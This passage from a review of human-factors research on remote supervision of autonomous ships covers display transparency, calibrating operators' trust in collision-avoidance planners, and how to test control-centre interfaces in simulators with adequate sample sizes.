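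The master in the survey by Jirak and colleagues also arrives late, which makes the task more like a remote operator's, but participants had no fixed deadline. Madsen and colleagues' students had a deadline and came to each ship without knowing its situation, but they had a whole bridge with a 120-degree view. Stroeve and colleagues' pilots worked only from a display, but their simulated aircraft responded within a second, which a cargo ship can't do. The boat trials by Christensen and colleagues used a real vessel and a 5G mobile link, but had no comparison display.

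### What people preferred, understood and did

The table gives each study's main findings. A dash means that none of them belongs in that column.

| Study | Participants and comparison | Preferred | Understood | Did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe's thesis | 34 navigators; four amounts of information | – | Better situation awareness | Task performance changed; workload did not |
| Madsen and colleagues, layers | Students and licensed navigators; different layers | Layers showing what happens next | Awareness not better at every level | Tended to decide passively |
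| Madsen and colleagues, route | 7 students; no comparison | Rated the experience 74% | Misread a route around two ships | – |
| Aylward and colleagues | 19 navigators; with and without advice | Playing ahead; simple interface | Could see how traffic might develop, but not how AIM chose | Said they dismissed advice that conflicted early on |
| Stroeve and colleagues | 9 remote pilots; heading bands or route | Route, 8 of 9 | Safe passage clearer with the route | Watched videos only |
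| Jose and colleagues | 4 officers; no comparison | Liked the comparisons | Said they understood the system better | Accepted 12 of 16 plans |
| Jirak and colleagues | 66 professionals and students; before and after seeing the assistant | Positive but cautious | Found the output easy to understand | Few said they changed their decision |
| Pharmer and colleagues | 56 psychology students; with and without confidence | – | – | No change in compliance or passing distance |
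| *Human factor influences on supervisory control* | 32 people; with and without decision support, among other conditions | – | – | Worse without support, with little time or with three vessels |

Van de Merwe's navigators reported no increase in workload, while Jose and colleagues' officers did. These results may not conflict, because the officers had to read sentences and were asked how quickly they could react. Van de Merwe's earlier review of 17 studies, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that results also vary with the measure. In one experiment, people looked at the display for longer when it contained more information. In another, reported workload rose, perhaps because there was more text to read, while other studies found no difference or a reduction. A display can therefore take longer to read without feeling harder to use,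 and in a two-minute encounter the reading time may matter more.

Decision support clearly affected performance in the remote supervision experiment but barely changed decisions in the survey by Jirak and colleagues. Time pressure is a likely explanation. People who can study a chart at leisure may work out the answer without help, but someone with 20 seconds and three vessels to supervise may not. Trust also stayed the same across Jirak and colleagues' two scenarios, whereas Aylward and colleagues' participants could lose trust in AIM within a single scenario. Jirak and colleagues' assistant never gave bad advice, so participants did not have that reason to distrust it.

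The remote pilots preferred a route to separate heading bands, and Van Dam's pilots mostly preferred an ecological display to such bands in complex traffic. These results don't conflict, but neither experiment compared a full solution space with a planned route, so a designer can't use them to choose between the two. Showing the route first and opening the solution space on request seems reasonable, though it hasn't been tested.

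Participants across the studies agreed most clearly that they wanted to see how an encounter would develop. Aylward and colleagues' navigators valued being able to play the encounter forward, Madsen and colleagues' students all asked for this, and the remote pilots liked seeing the predicted route and passing distance. A centre should probably provide such a preview, but its popularity is weak evidence that it helps operators catch mistakes. A simulation would also leave out any boat that the sensors had missed.

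## Matching operators' trust to the system's reliability

An operator who likes a display and trusts the system behind it can still let a bad manoeuvre go ahead. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People can also rely on automation too little, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

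### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the software, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator who lets the 40° turn go ahead is relying on the planner whether or not they trust it. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill. An operator who is busy with another ship may accept a plan they don't trust. Confident shiphandlers may override the planner even when they trust it.

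Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. A remote centre can more practically compare the system's reliability with operators' reliance on it than with their trust, because a log can record what operators did.

Operators' trust needs to match the system's reliability in each situation, not only on average. Lee and See also consider how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes (resolution), and whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment (specificity). An operator with good resolution and specificity might rely on the planner for one crossing ship in clear weather, check it carefully with four ships in fog, and trust the engine monitoring fully in both cases.

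Raising operators' scores on a trust questionnaire is therefore not always an improvement, because it makes the ship less safe if they already trust the planner too much. The scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, the correlation between students' trust and how often they followed an aid's advice ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so trust accounted for 20% to 45% of the variation. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation between the two across individuals.

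### Measuring calibration from behaviour

Suppose that a centre reviews 200 encounters in which the planner proposed a manoeuvre. These numbers are invented:

| | Operator intervened | Operator let the plan go ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan was wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Plan was sound | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The operator caught 8 of 10 errors (80%) and interrupted 19 of 190 sound plans (10%). Only 8 of the 27 interventions, about 30%, were necessary, largely because errors were rare. With 190 sound plans, even a modest rate of needless intervention produces more interruptions than there are errors to catch. Compared with never intervening, the operator prevented 8 errors but made 19 needless interruptions. This is worthwhile if an uncorrected error is more than 19 / 8 ≈ 2.4 times as bad as a needless interruption, as it surely is when the error could cause a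 collision.

Simpler measures can be misleading. The operator made the right decision in 179 encounters, or 89.5%, but someone who never intervened would have been right in 95%. The share of plans accepted has the same problem, because an operator who rejected 27 plans at random would also accept 86.5% of them but would catch only one or two errors.

Assessors also need to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. Signal detection theory does this with a measure called d′, which converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts them:

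d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

Suppose the operator becomes more suspicious and catches 9 errors (90%) but interrupts 38 sound plans (20%). d′ is still 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, so the operator is more willing to step in but no better at telling good plans from bad. A new display that produced this change would have made the operator more cautious, which may be useful, without improving their understanding.

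Reviewers have to decide afterwards which plans were wrong. When an operator intervenes, the original plan is never carried out, so reviewers have to reconstruct its likely outcome from the logs. They should count an intervention as catching an error only if it came in time. In the crossing encounter, an operator who rejected a bad plan after ten minutes would have recognised the error but prevented little.

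### Why rare errors are hard

Ten errors are too few to measure precisely how often an operator catches them. If an operator catches 8 of 10, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, so a centre could easily credit a new display with an improvement that was due to chance.

Real planners should err much less often. If one plan in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who supervises 1,000 manoeuvres a year has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in that year, which would suggest that the planner is always right. Seeing ten errors would take about a decade, and software updates would change the planner long before then.

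In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with varied maritime experience watched a simulated autonomous ship avoid a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust grew during routine sailing, fell sharply while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. A single questionnaire at the end would not have shown the fall.

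Participants trusted the ship more when it followed the collision rules and turned at a suitable time, and less when it turned very late or very early. Rule 16 requires a give-way ship to act early, so designers who tuned the timing to maximise trust might delay a turn that should start sooner. The participants only watched, so the experiment measured their attitude and not whether they would have intervened.

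### A confidence figure that didn't help

In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested whether a confidence figure would help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Pharmer and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the same experiment in 2025. Online, 56 psychology students each worked through 40 short encounters, with one other ship in each. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change. Students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre. They could turn by 15° or 30° but couldn't change speed, and were scored after every encounter.

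Caskade's advice to stay on course was always right, but 8 of its 32 recommended turns were wrong. Half the students also saw a percentage for its confidence, which was lower when a left and a right turn would give similar passing distances and the choice was therefore harder. The last column combines both groups:

| Difficulty | Turns advised | Advice correct | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
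|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

The confidence figure didn't significantly change how often students followed the advice. They followed 75.3% of the recommended turns with it and 72.2% without. The figure was supposed to help students reject errors, but they followed wrong advice more often with it (60.6%) than without it (51.3%), though this difference was not significant either.

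Students followed 74% of the turns the aid recommended, and about 75% of its recommendations were correct. Their overall rate of reliance therefore nearly matched the aid's reliability, but they still followed more than half of the bad advice.

The confidence figure was unlikely to help because it varied by only 15 percentage points while the aid's accuracy varied by about 40. It therefore understated the aid's reliability in easy encounters and overstated it in hard ones, the same fault as in a badly calibrated detector score. Students also followed less advice in harder encounters whether or not they saw the figure, perhaps because they had learned from their scores that the aid did worse there. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since it had eight errors per student and two groups of about 28.

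In the published results, students who followed the aid when it was wrong passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it. The aid's errors may have concerned efficiency or the rules more than distance, or the table may contain a mistake. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about whether people reject dangerous plans, though it is better evidence that showing a single percentage beside a recommendation is unlikely to help much.

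In another experiment in the 2025 paper, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that Caskade now considered the collision regulations as well as safety and efficiency. The students followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in an earlier experiment with a version that ignored the regulations. They also followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which goes against the usual rule. The paper compares this with 48% in the earlier experiment, but elsewhere it gives the earlier figure as 63%, so the improvement is uncertain. The aid itself had also changed, so the explanation may not be the only reason the results differed.

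For a ship, greater willingness to accept a left turn could be good or bad. In the experiment, the left turn was sometimes the best choice. In the crossing encounter, an operator who knows that the planner "considers the COLREGs" might accept the 16° turn to port because they assume the departure from Rule 15 is justified.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance at sea

Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, interviewed 11 people who work with uncrewed vessels. Seven had operated them, and the other four knew the field from development, trials or certification. Lynch asked them when they would trust a small vessel surveying a coastal area, what would damage that trust and what would repair it.

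Many of their doubts were about equipment, such as wrong positions, cameras with too little range and links that failed without warning. One participant stopped trusting all the information from a vessel after its AIS failed, although its position was still correct. In Lee and See's terms, that trust had low functional specificity. This is understandable when operators can't look out of the window to check, but it could lead them to discard good radar data along with the bad AIS data. Another lost trust after thruster and communication faults kept recurring at random and nobody could explain them.

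Participants also described over-reliance. One said crews can get used to an alarm that always sounds and stop checking whether the fault is real. Lynch also cites an experiment in which 70% of navigation officers monitoring a radar display failed to detect that the ship's gyrocompass was drifting. In another study she cites, possibly the Land's End exercise described earlier, navigation students were slow to stop trusting a faulty system even though most said they trusted their systems only slightly.

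Lynch drew 41 principles for design and training from the interviews. Twenty-seven passages supported giving operators several sources to compare, but only one supported showing which object a collision-avoidance system is avoiding, what it will do and why. These counts reflect the example as well as the participants' priorities, since the actions of a survey vessel following a set pattern seldom need explaining. Still, the counts suggest giving operators several sources to compare before adding explanations, because explanations are of little use to an operator who doubts the position and camera picture behind them.

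Under-reliance can begin before anyone uses a system. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports that a study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology identified 12 reasons for this low confidence. Captains and mates on Norwegian ships were concerned about technical safety. Such doubts may be justified, so a centre should compare them with the system's record before trying to change them. Lynch also cites research on Royal Navy operators who left several automated systems unused because they didn't trust them. In a remote centre, an operator who personally steers every encounter can't supervise six ships. While steering one, the operator may give the other five less attention than the planner would need.

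### Trust on the other bridge

Officers on other ships also have to decide whether to believe an autonomous vessel. *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that answers VHF radio calls about a ship's status, decisions and intentions, so that its operator doesn't have to. Boote's *How ship drones will soon communicate independently* explains that the prototype combined several AI models, replied in speech, and was compared with a human officer in the same ship simulator scenario. The prototype gave coherent answers, but people found it less trustworthy than the officer.

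That result doesn't show whether people trusted the system too little. They did if its answers were as accurate as the officer's, but they were right to be cautious if it sometimes described a manoeuvre that the planner wasn't going to make. Christensen and colleagues note that the study argued for linking the interface more closely to the ship's autonomous system and keeping the remote centre in an oversight role.

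In the crossing encounter, the officer of the westbound ship might ask what own ship intends. A true answer, "turning to starboard, passing astern of you", helps only if the officer believes it and holds course, but a false answer is dangerous if the officer does the same. An assessor should therefore compare every spoken answer with the planner's log as well as ask listeners how much they trusted it. The remote operator should also see the answer, because vetoing the manoeuvre would make what own ship told the other vessel untrue.

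### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Explanations should improve reliance because they give an operator something to check. A meta-analysis cited by Pharmer and colleagues found that transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate, and made them depend on it more. The benefits appeared in normal operation and when the automation failed.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Chen and colleagues measured complacency by counting how often people accepted wrong recommendations from a software agent. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while the agent recommended route changes. When they had information only about the current route, showing the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. Adding ambiguous information increased complacency again, worsened performance and left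 trust less well calibrated.

In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. People who can inspect the suggested route themselves may have less need of the reasons for it. If so, that would be a reason for a ship's display to show the traffic and depths in the water the planned turn leads into before adding more text.

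Explanations can also raise trust without improving understanding. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 45 students monitored a simulated ground vehicle. One group saw the vehicle's current status, another also saw the reasons for its behaviour, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. On one trust questionnaire, scores rose only in the group that saw reasons without predictions, but the groups' situation awareness didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore did not demonstrate the claim in the paper's summary that such displays could improve situation awareness.

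The invented review of 200 encounters shows how persuading operators to accept more plans could be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose a new explanation reduces needless interventions from 19 to 10, but also reduces the errors caught from 8 to 5. The operator now accepts 185 plans instead of 173 and makes 185 right decisions instead of 179. Trust scores would probably rise as well. But the operator now misses 5 errors instead of 2.

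The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "explanation" covers very different things. An operator can check each of the three statements in "Crossing, give way, one vessel detected" against the chart and the camera, but "Safest available manoeuvre, 94% confidence" gives them nothing to check and can only reassure or worry them. Designers should prefer reasons that an operator could find to be false, and buyers should ask for separate results for wrong plans and sound ones.

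### Ways to improve calibration

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can be based on: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust based on only one of them can be volatile. The measures below supply different parts of this information, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Reliability by situation.** Caskade was right about three-quarters of the time when it recommended a turn, but its accuracy ranged from 59% to 100% depending on the situation. A ship's display could show the planner's record for encounters similar to the present one, such as crossings with one other ship in good visibility. The display must also show the number of encounters, because no errors in 50 encounters is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. The confidence experiment suggests that operators may ignore a percentage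 shown on its own. A category such as "rarely tested: three or more ships in fog" might be more useful, but that also needs testing.

**Warnings near the limits of the operational envelope** spare operators from having to work out when to rely on the system less. If the limit for visibility is 2 miles, and visibility is 3 miles and falling by half a mile every ten minutes, a warning now gives 20 minutes' notice, while an alert at the limit gives none. Christensen and colleagues argue that supervising a large fleet will require reliable monitors of this kind. They also propose a fast check that compares the camera picture with past experience and raises an alert when the scene is unusual, but they have only small-scale evidence that it works at sea. None of the experiments above measured whether such warnings improve reliance. Frequent false warnings could lead operators to ignore them, as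 happened with the alarms Lynch's participant described.

Operators will probably remember **past errors** more easily than a reliability percentage. Lee and See, as cited by Boyce and colleagues, recommend displaying the automation's past performance and teaching operators about its limits. Lynch's participants wanted an explanation after a failure and time to rebuild trust, and she recommends logbooks and handover notes that record earlier faults. This evidence is advice and opinion rather than a test of the method. Caskade's students received a score after every encounter, but operators of real ships get much less feedback, because a ship that passes safely may have followed a poor plan and been lucky. A centre could provide more feedback by replaying a few encounters after each watch, including some in which nobody intervened. It should also mark which errors a software update has fixed,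 or operators will keep distrusting the system because of faults it no longer has.

Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the plan, as suggested earlier, would also give the centre a record of how often operators and the planner disagree. The question can be short, such as "Which ship will you act for, and which way?" None of the experiments described here tested this method. It takes time, and an operator who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it. It therefore suits training and encounters that the software detects early, and the plan should appear automatically if the operator doesn't answer within, say, ten seconds.

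**Training with failures** has the most evidence, but the results are mixed. Lynch cites studies in which practising abnormal operations gave people more realistic expectations of automation and made them less likely to overtrust it. She also cites an experiment in which trust-calibration training for operators of remotely piloted aircraft reduced the effect of failures on their trust but did not help them detect more failures.

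Exercises should therefore include the errors operators will have to spot, such as a turn to port across another ship's bow, a crossing labelled as head-on, and a fishing boat that appears on camera but not in the vessel count. Most of the plans in each session should still be sound. If every exercise contains a failure, trainees can score full marks by rejecting every plan, and they may take that habit back to the centre.

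## Testing an interface in a full-mission simulator

Errors planted in training exercises can also test the display itself. A full-mission simulator reproduces the whole workplace and voyage, so an operator can watch six ships for an uneventful hour before one of them plans a turn across another vessel's bow. Testers can stage that turn safely and repeat it identically for every operator, which is impossible at sea.

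Under section 9.12.2 of the MASS Code, remote operators should take an active part in validating a system "in real-case scenarios" before certification. IMO doesn't specify how many operators should take part or what they must achieve, so a company could satisfy the wording with two operators and a single afternoon of testing. The code's definition of validation is more demanding, since testing should prove the system effective, dependable and safe in real-world operation, and cover normal, abnormal and adverse conditions.

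A simulator can't prove all of that, but its results can count towards approval. The flag administration may issue a provisional certificate before full-scale trials if the company has tested the individual systems and the results of any simulations are acceptable. The certificate allows trials in a specified area for a specified period.

### Planning the evaluation

The plan should start with a claim that the results could disprove, such as that ship's officers supervising six coastal cargo ships stop unsafe manoeuvres in time more often with this display than with a chart, a list of CPA values and the same alerts. "The display improves situation awareness" is too vague. The claim should also specify the type of water. Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021), in *Design for resilient human-system interaction in autonomy*, distinguish small urban craft, inland barges, coastal ships and ocean ships,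 and describe navigation as demanding on the coast but not in the open ocean. A successful trial with a canal ferry therefore doesn't show that the display works for a coastal cargo ship.

Participants should be people the centre would hire, with the training it would give them. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. But 32 participants are too few to show that the two groups are interchangeable, so the result doesn't by itself justify recruiting gamers because they are easier to find.

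The comparison display should be the one the centre would otherwise install. Both displays need the same sensor data, alerts and training time. If the new display also gave its alert a minute earlier, the trial couldn't show whether the layout or the extra minute had helped.

Testers then need situations to script. Neurohr and colleagues propose a hazard database to support the certification of remote centres, organised by sources of hazard that they derive from a centre's functions. Working through such a list makes it harder to test only the failures that the designers had in mind. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, so the script should include plenty of both. Here is how the crossing encounter could supply a set of tests:

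| Situation | Script | The operator passes by |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The planner proposes the 40° turn to starboard | Letting the turn go ahead |
| Degraded | AIS fails and the link slows down before the same turn | Saying which information is missing or old, and checking the plan against radar |
| Misleading plan | The planner proposes the 16° turn to port | Stopping it before it starts and choosing a safe alternative |
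| Misleading picture | The 40° turn leads towards a fishing boat that only the camera shows | Stopping or changing the turn in time to keep clear of the boat |
| Two ships at once | Another ship raises an alarm during the countdown | Handing over one ship, with someone responsible for each alert throughout |

As in training, most plans should be sound.

The session also needs long quiet periods. An operator who gets an emergency every ten minutes is doing a different job from one who watches six ships on an ocean passage. A two-hour session with one critical event at an unpredictable time would be more realistic, and some sessions should have no critical event. This takes a lot of simulator time, because 34 operators would need 68 hours to face one critical event each. A centre could use short sessions to check whether operators understand the display and keep the long ones for the events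 they are most likely to miss.

The company has to agree its evaluation criteria with the administration, and they should set numerical limits for missed errors and for needless interventions before the first session. They should also decide in advance how to treat a session in which the simulator crashes or a participant misunderstands the instructions. Otherwise the testers could exclude inconvenient results, even with honest intentions.

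In the debrief, participants should describe what the ship was doing and why before anyone shows them a replay. After trials on a research boat, Christensen and colleagues asked participants questions such as whether they had understood what happened. It is easy to say yes to that. "Which vessel was the turn meant to avoid?" is a better question because participants can get it wrong. The testers should also ask participants not to tell colleagues about the fishing boat until everyone has taken part.

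### Measures and their weaknesses

The situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know during the task. Testers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. In the crossing encounter, they might ask where the other ship is, which ship must give way, and on which side own ship will pass. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

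SAGAT gives objective scores, but it interrupts the event, and a question about small boats reminds the operator to look for them afterwards. Testers should therefore time responses in separate sessions. SAGAT also depends on memory. An operator may sensibly read the CPA from the screen when needed instead of memorising it, and would then do badly with the screen blank.

Questionnaires avoid the interruption, but operators who missed the fishing boat don't know that they should give themselves a lower score. The situation awareness rating technique (SART) combines people's ratings of their own understanding, the demands on their attention and the attention they had available:

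SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used SART to compare visual, touch and combined warnings for people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their awareness higher with touch warnings, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual warnings alone, and did not rate their workload higher. This is encouraging for a centre whose operators already watch several screens, but the ratings don't show whether people missed fewer hazards. Workload was also closely linked to the demands of the situation, which is unsurprising because the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing.

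The workload questionnaire in that study was the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Testers often average the six ratings. A single rating after a session can hide a short overload. If workload were 20 out of 100 for 28 minutes and 90 for the last two, the average over time would be only 25, though the last two minutes are the ones that matter. A low score can also mean that the operator was bored and had stopped paying attention.

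Eye tracking records where people look without interrupting them. It can show that an operator never looked at the camera picture, but not whether an operator who did look understood it. Equipment problems can also reduce the usable data from an already small study. *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023) reports usable recordings from only six of eight participants, and from only four during the most important event.

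Testers have to define when the clock starts for response times, for example when the fishing boat first appears on camera, when the planner announces the turn, or when an alert sounds. They should also time noticing and acting separately, since a better display may shorten the first and a better control the second. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, uses expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take control of a merchant ship. According to a summary by Christensen and colleagues, that time includes walking to the controls. A simulator trial could check such estimates if participants start where they would normally be.

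The main result should be the share of operators who acted before the turn began, because an average response time leaves out operators who never respond. If eight out of ten operators stop the port turn after an average of 90 seconds and the other two never notice it, reporting only the average would hide the two failures.

The planner can achieve a safe CPA without the operator's help, so the CPA that the ships actually reach is not enough to judge the operator, even though it seems the most direct measure of safety. In the normal scenario, own ship passes at about 1.2 miles even if the operator is asleep. If nobody stops the 16° turn to port, own ship still passes a mile clear, so a test that measured only CPA would count that session as a success. Assessors also need to check whether own ship followed the rules and on which side it passed.

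Wrong and missing interventions are the measure closest to what the centre needs to know, and the earlier section on trust explains how to count them. But each critical event gives only a pass or a fail, so a test needs many operators to produce a convincing result.

### What a small trial can prove

If every operator passes, the failure rate in the trial is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect result would still happen 5% of the time. If n operators each pass one independent trial, it is:

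upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Operators, all passing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 34 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Two of the transparency experiments described earlier had seven and 34 participants. Even if all seven operators in a test succeeded, the result would be compatible with one in three operators failing in service.

The earlier example requirement for the MASS Code's "ample time" was that 19 out of 20 trial operators act before the last safe moment. This is also weaker than it looks, because with one failure in 20 the upper limit on the failure rate is about 22%. To show that no more than 5% of operators would fail, the company would need to test 59 operators without a failure, or 93 with one.

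Giving each operator several trials helps less than it seems to. Someone who misreads the symbol for a planned turn will probably misread it every time. If the results of one operator's trials have a correlation of r, a rough estimate of the number of independent trials is:

(operators × trials each) / (1 + (trials each − 1) × r)

If seven operators each complete five trials, and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.3, the 35 trials provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. If all were passes, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be roughly 17%, instead of the 8% obtained by treating all 35 as independent.

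Comparing two displays takes even more people. Suppose operators really catch 70% of bad plans with the old display and 90% with the new one. A trial would need about 62 operators per display to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With 17 per display, the chance would be less than one in three, so a company could easily abandon a much better display.

Each operator could instead use both displays, which usually reduces the number of operators needed. But an operator who has just missed a fishing boat will look for one next time, so the testers would need two different scenarios of similar difficulty. Half the operators should start with each display.

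A company that can't recruit 59 qualified operators can still find serious faults with a trial of ten, because a problem that affects 30% of operators has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in a group that size. The approval file should present the trial as a search for faults, not as proof of a low failure rate.

### Evaluations of whole interfaces

Much of this research comes from the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which Alsos, Veitch and colleagues describe as a flexible research facility in *NTNU Shore Control Lab* (2022). At the lab, in Trondheim's harbour at Nyhavna, researchers test interfaces, working methods and tools at full scale (NTNU Shore Control Lab, *Designing safer maritime operations from shore*). The doctoral thesis *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, 2023) describes the lab itself as a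 prototype of a remote centre and reports that simulations helped to design its interface and define the supervisor's role.

Veitch also led the experiment with navigators and gamers, who supervised simulated ferries, according to the dataset he published with it. The experiment varied five things, each with two settings: the participant's background, the number of vessels, the time available, whether decision support was available, and whether the participant first monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes. There were as many participants as combinations (2⁵ = 32), and each comparison could use everyone's results, which made good use of a small group. But with about one person per combination, the experiment couldn't reliably measure the worst case, in which a participant had three vessels, 20 seconds and no decision support.

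The order of events was also fixed, and the problem that participants had to notice themselves always came second. By then they knew that things could go wrong, so they may have been more alert than an operator on an ordinary watch.

The participants in Høstmark and colleagues' study were experienced navigators, half of whom now worked in vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping from shore. In the simulation, each supervised three cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord in haze for about 12 minutes. Two screens showed maps and a third showed video from the ships. The researchers had recorded the scenario to make it identical for everyone, so participants could only say what they would do. The study therefore couldn't measure how quickly they took control or how far apart the ships passed as a result.

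Five of the six participants with usable recordings looked mostly at the maps. When one of the ships was on a collision course with a leisure boat, they looked more at the video. Høstmark and colleagues conclude that operators prefer video as stress increases. But the boat was visible on the map and not in the ship's camera view, so the participants may have been searching the video for a boat they couldn't find. Eye tracking alone can't show which explanation is right. A designer can more safely conclude that operators need both views and a way to find the same object in each.

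Gusev, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built a workstation called Prometheus for steering vessels remotely. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how they developed it over seven design rounds, using feedback from operators, usability tests and biometric measurements. The first versions included a single screen in a van. The later cockpit had a 225° panoramic display, directional sound and controls with tactile feedback. They tested it with milliAmpere1, a small autonomous ferry.

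Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports substantially better situation awareness and lower mental load, but doesn't give any scores or the number of participants. Several features also changed during development, so it isn't clear how much the panorama, the sound or the controls contributed. A feeling of being aboard is valuable to someone steering one ferry, but could make it harder to keep track of five others.

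Christensen and colleagues adapted this workstation for their handover trials with the same ferry. They describe the original design as putting the camera view first and clearly showing who is in control, but several of their five participants couldn't tell whether the software was steering. The researchers had added their own screens for the detected hazard, so the original design may not be at fault. The confusion does show that a workstation needs retesting after someone adds a function.

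| Evaluation | Vessel | Participants | Vessels each | Could they take control? | Compared with another display? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human factor influences on supervisory control* | Simulated ferries | 32 | 1 or 3 | Yes | With and without decision support |
| Høstmark and colleagues | Recorded simulation of cargo ships | 8 | 3 | No | No |
| Prometheus, as reported by Ocean Autonomy Cluster | Real 5-metre ferry | Not given | 1 | Yes | Not reported |
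| Christensen and colleagues | Real 5-metre ferry | 5 | 1, but told to imagine 10 | Yes | No |

None of these evaluations combined several ships, a long watch and a comparison between complete displays. Christensen and colleagues write that they know of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The two-person review of the Chalmers ferry design doesn't provide one, because it didn't use a live simulation.

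### From the simulator to the sea

People in a simulator know when the test starts and expect something to happen. Moving the test to a real vessel doesn't necessarily change that. Christensen and colleagues' participants knew there would be a hazard, though not that it would be a diver's flag. They waited beside the workstation until the boat had begun its avoidance manoeuvre. A centre could get closer to normal conditions by hiding a few staged events in several weeks of ordinary watches.

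An operator ashore could supervise a real ship while the crew aboard remain in charge. The operator would record what they would do, and the testers would compare it with what the crew did. This would show how often alerts occur and how many are unnecessary. Dangerous encounters would be rare, so the testers could occasionally show the operator a false plan, such as the 16° turn to port, without sending it to the steering. The crew would have to know about it, and the test would have to stop at once if a real problem arose. The MASS Code also calls for extra layers of protection while a ship is being tested, such as a different mode of operation from the final design.

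Simulated data links often work perfectly unless someone programs them to fail. A centre could record the delays, lost connections and poor video on a ship's data link during several weeks at sea and replay them in the simulator. That would be more realistic than adding the same two-second delay to every session.

Real consequences are harder to reproduce in a simulator. Participants may take risks because nobody can get hurt, or be unusually careful because researchers are watching. Sea trials have a similar problem when a crew is aboard, because the operator knows the crew can step in. The company could reduce the crew's role in stages and check whether operators respond more slowly or intervene more often as their responsibility grows. If they do, the simulator results were too optimistic, or at least reflected different behaviour.

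NTNU's *ROC & human factors* describes a project task to test prototypes with end users at the university's simulator centre in Ålesund and aboard the research vessel Gunnerus. Running the same harmless encounters in both places would show whether operators' response times in the simulator match those at sea. If they match, an administration would have more reason to trust simulator results for encounters that are too dangerous to stage at sea.

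Under the MASS Code, a certified centre needs an additional survey after major modifications, which can include software updates. A company should therefore keep its test scenarios and run them again when the display or planner changes, using operators who haven't seen those scenarios. A few operators would be enough to reveal that an update had made the stop button hard to find, but detecting a rise in the rate of missed errors from 5% to 10% would take many more.
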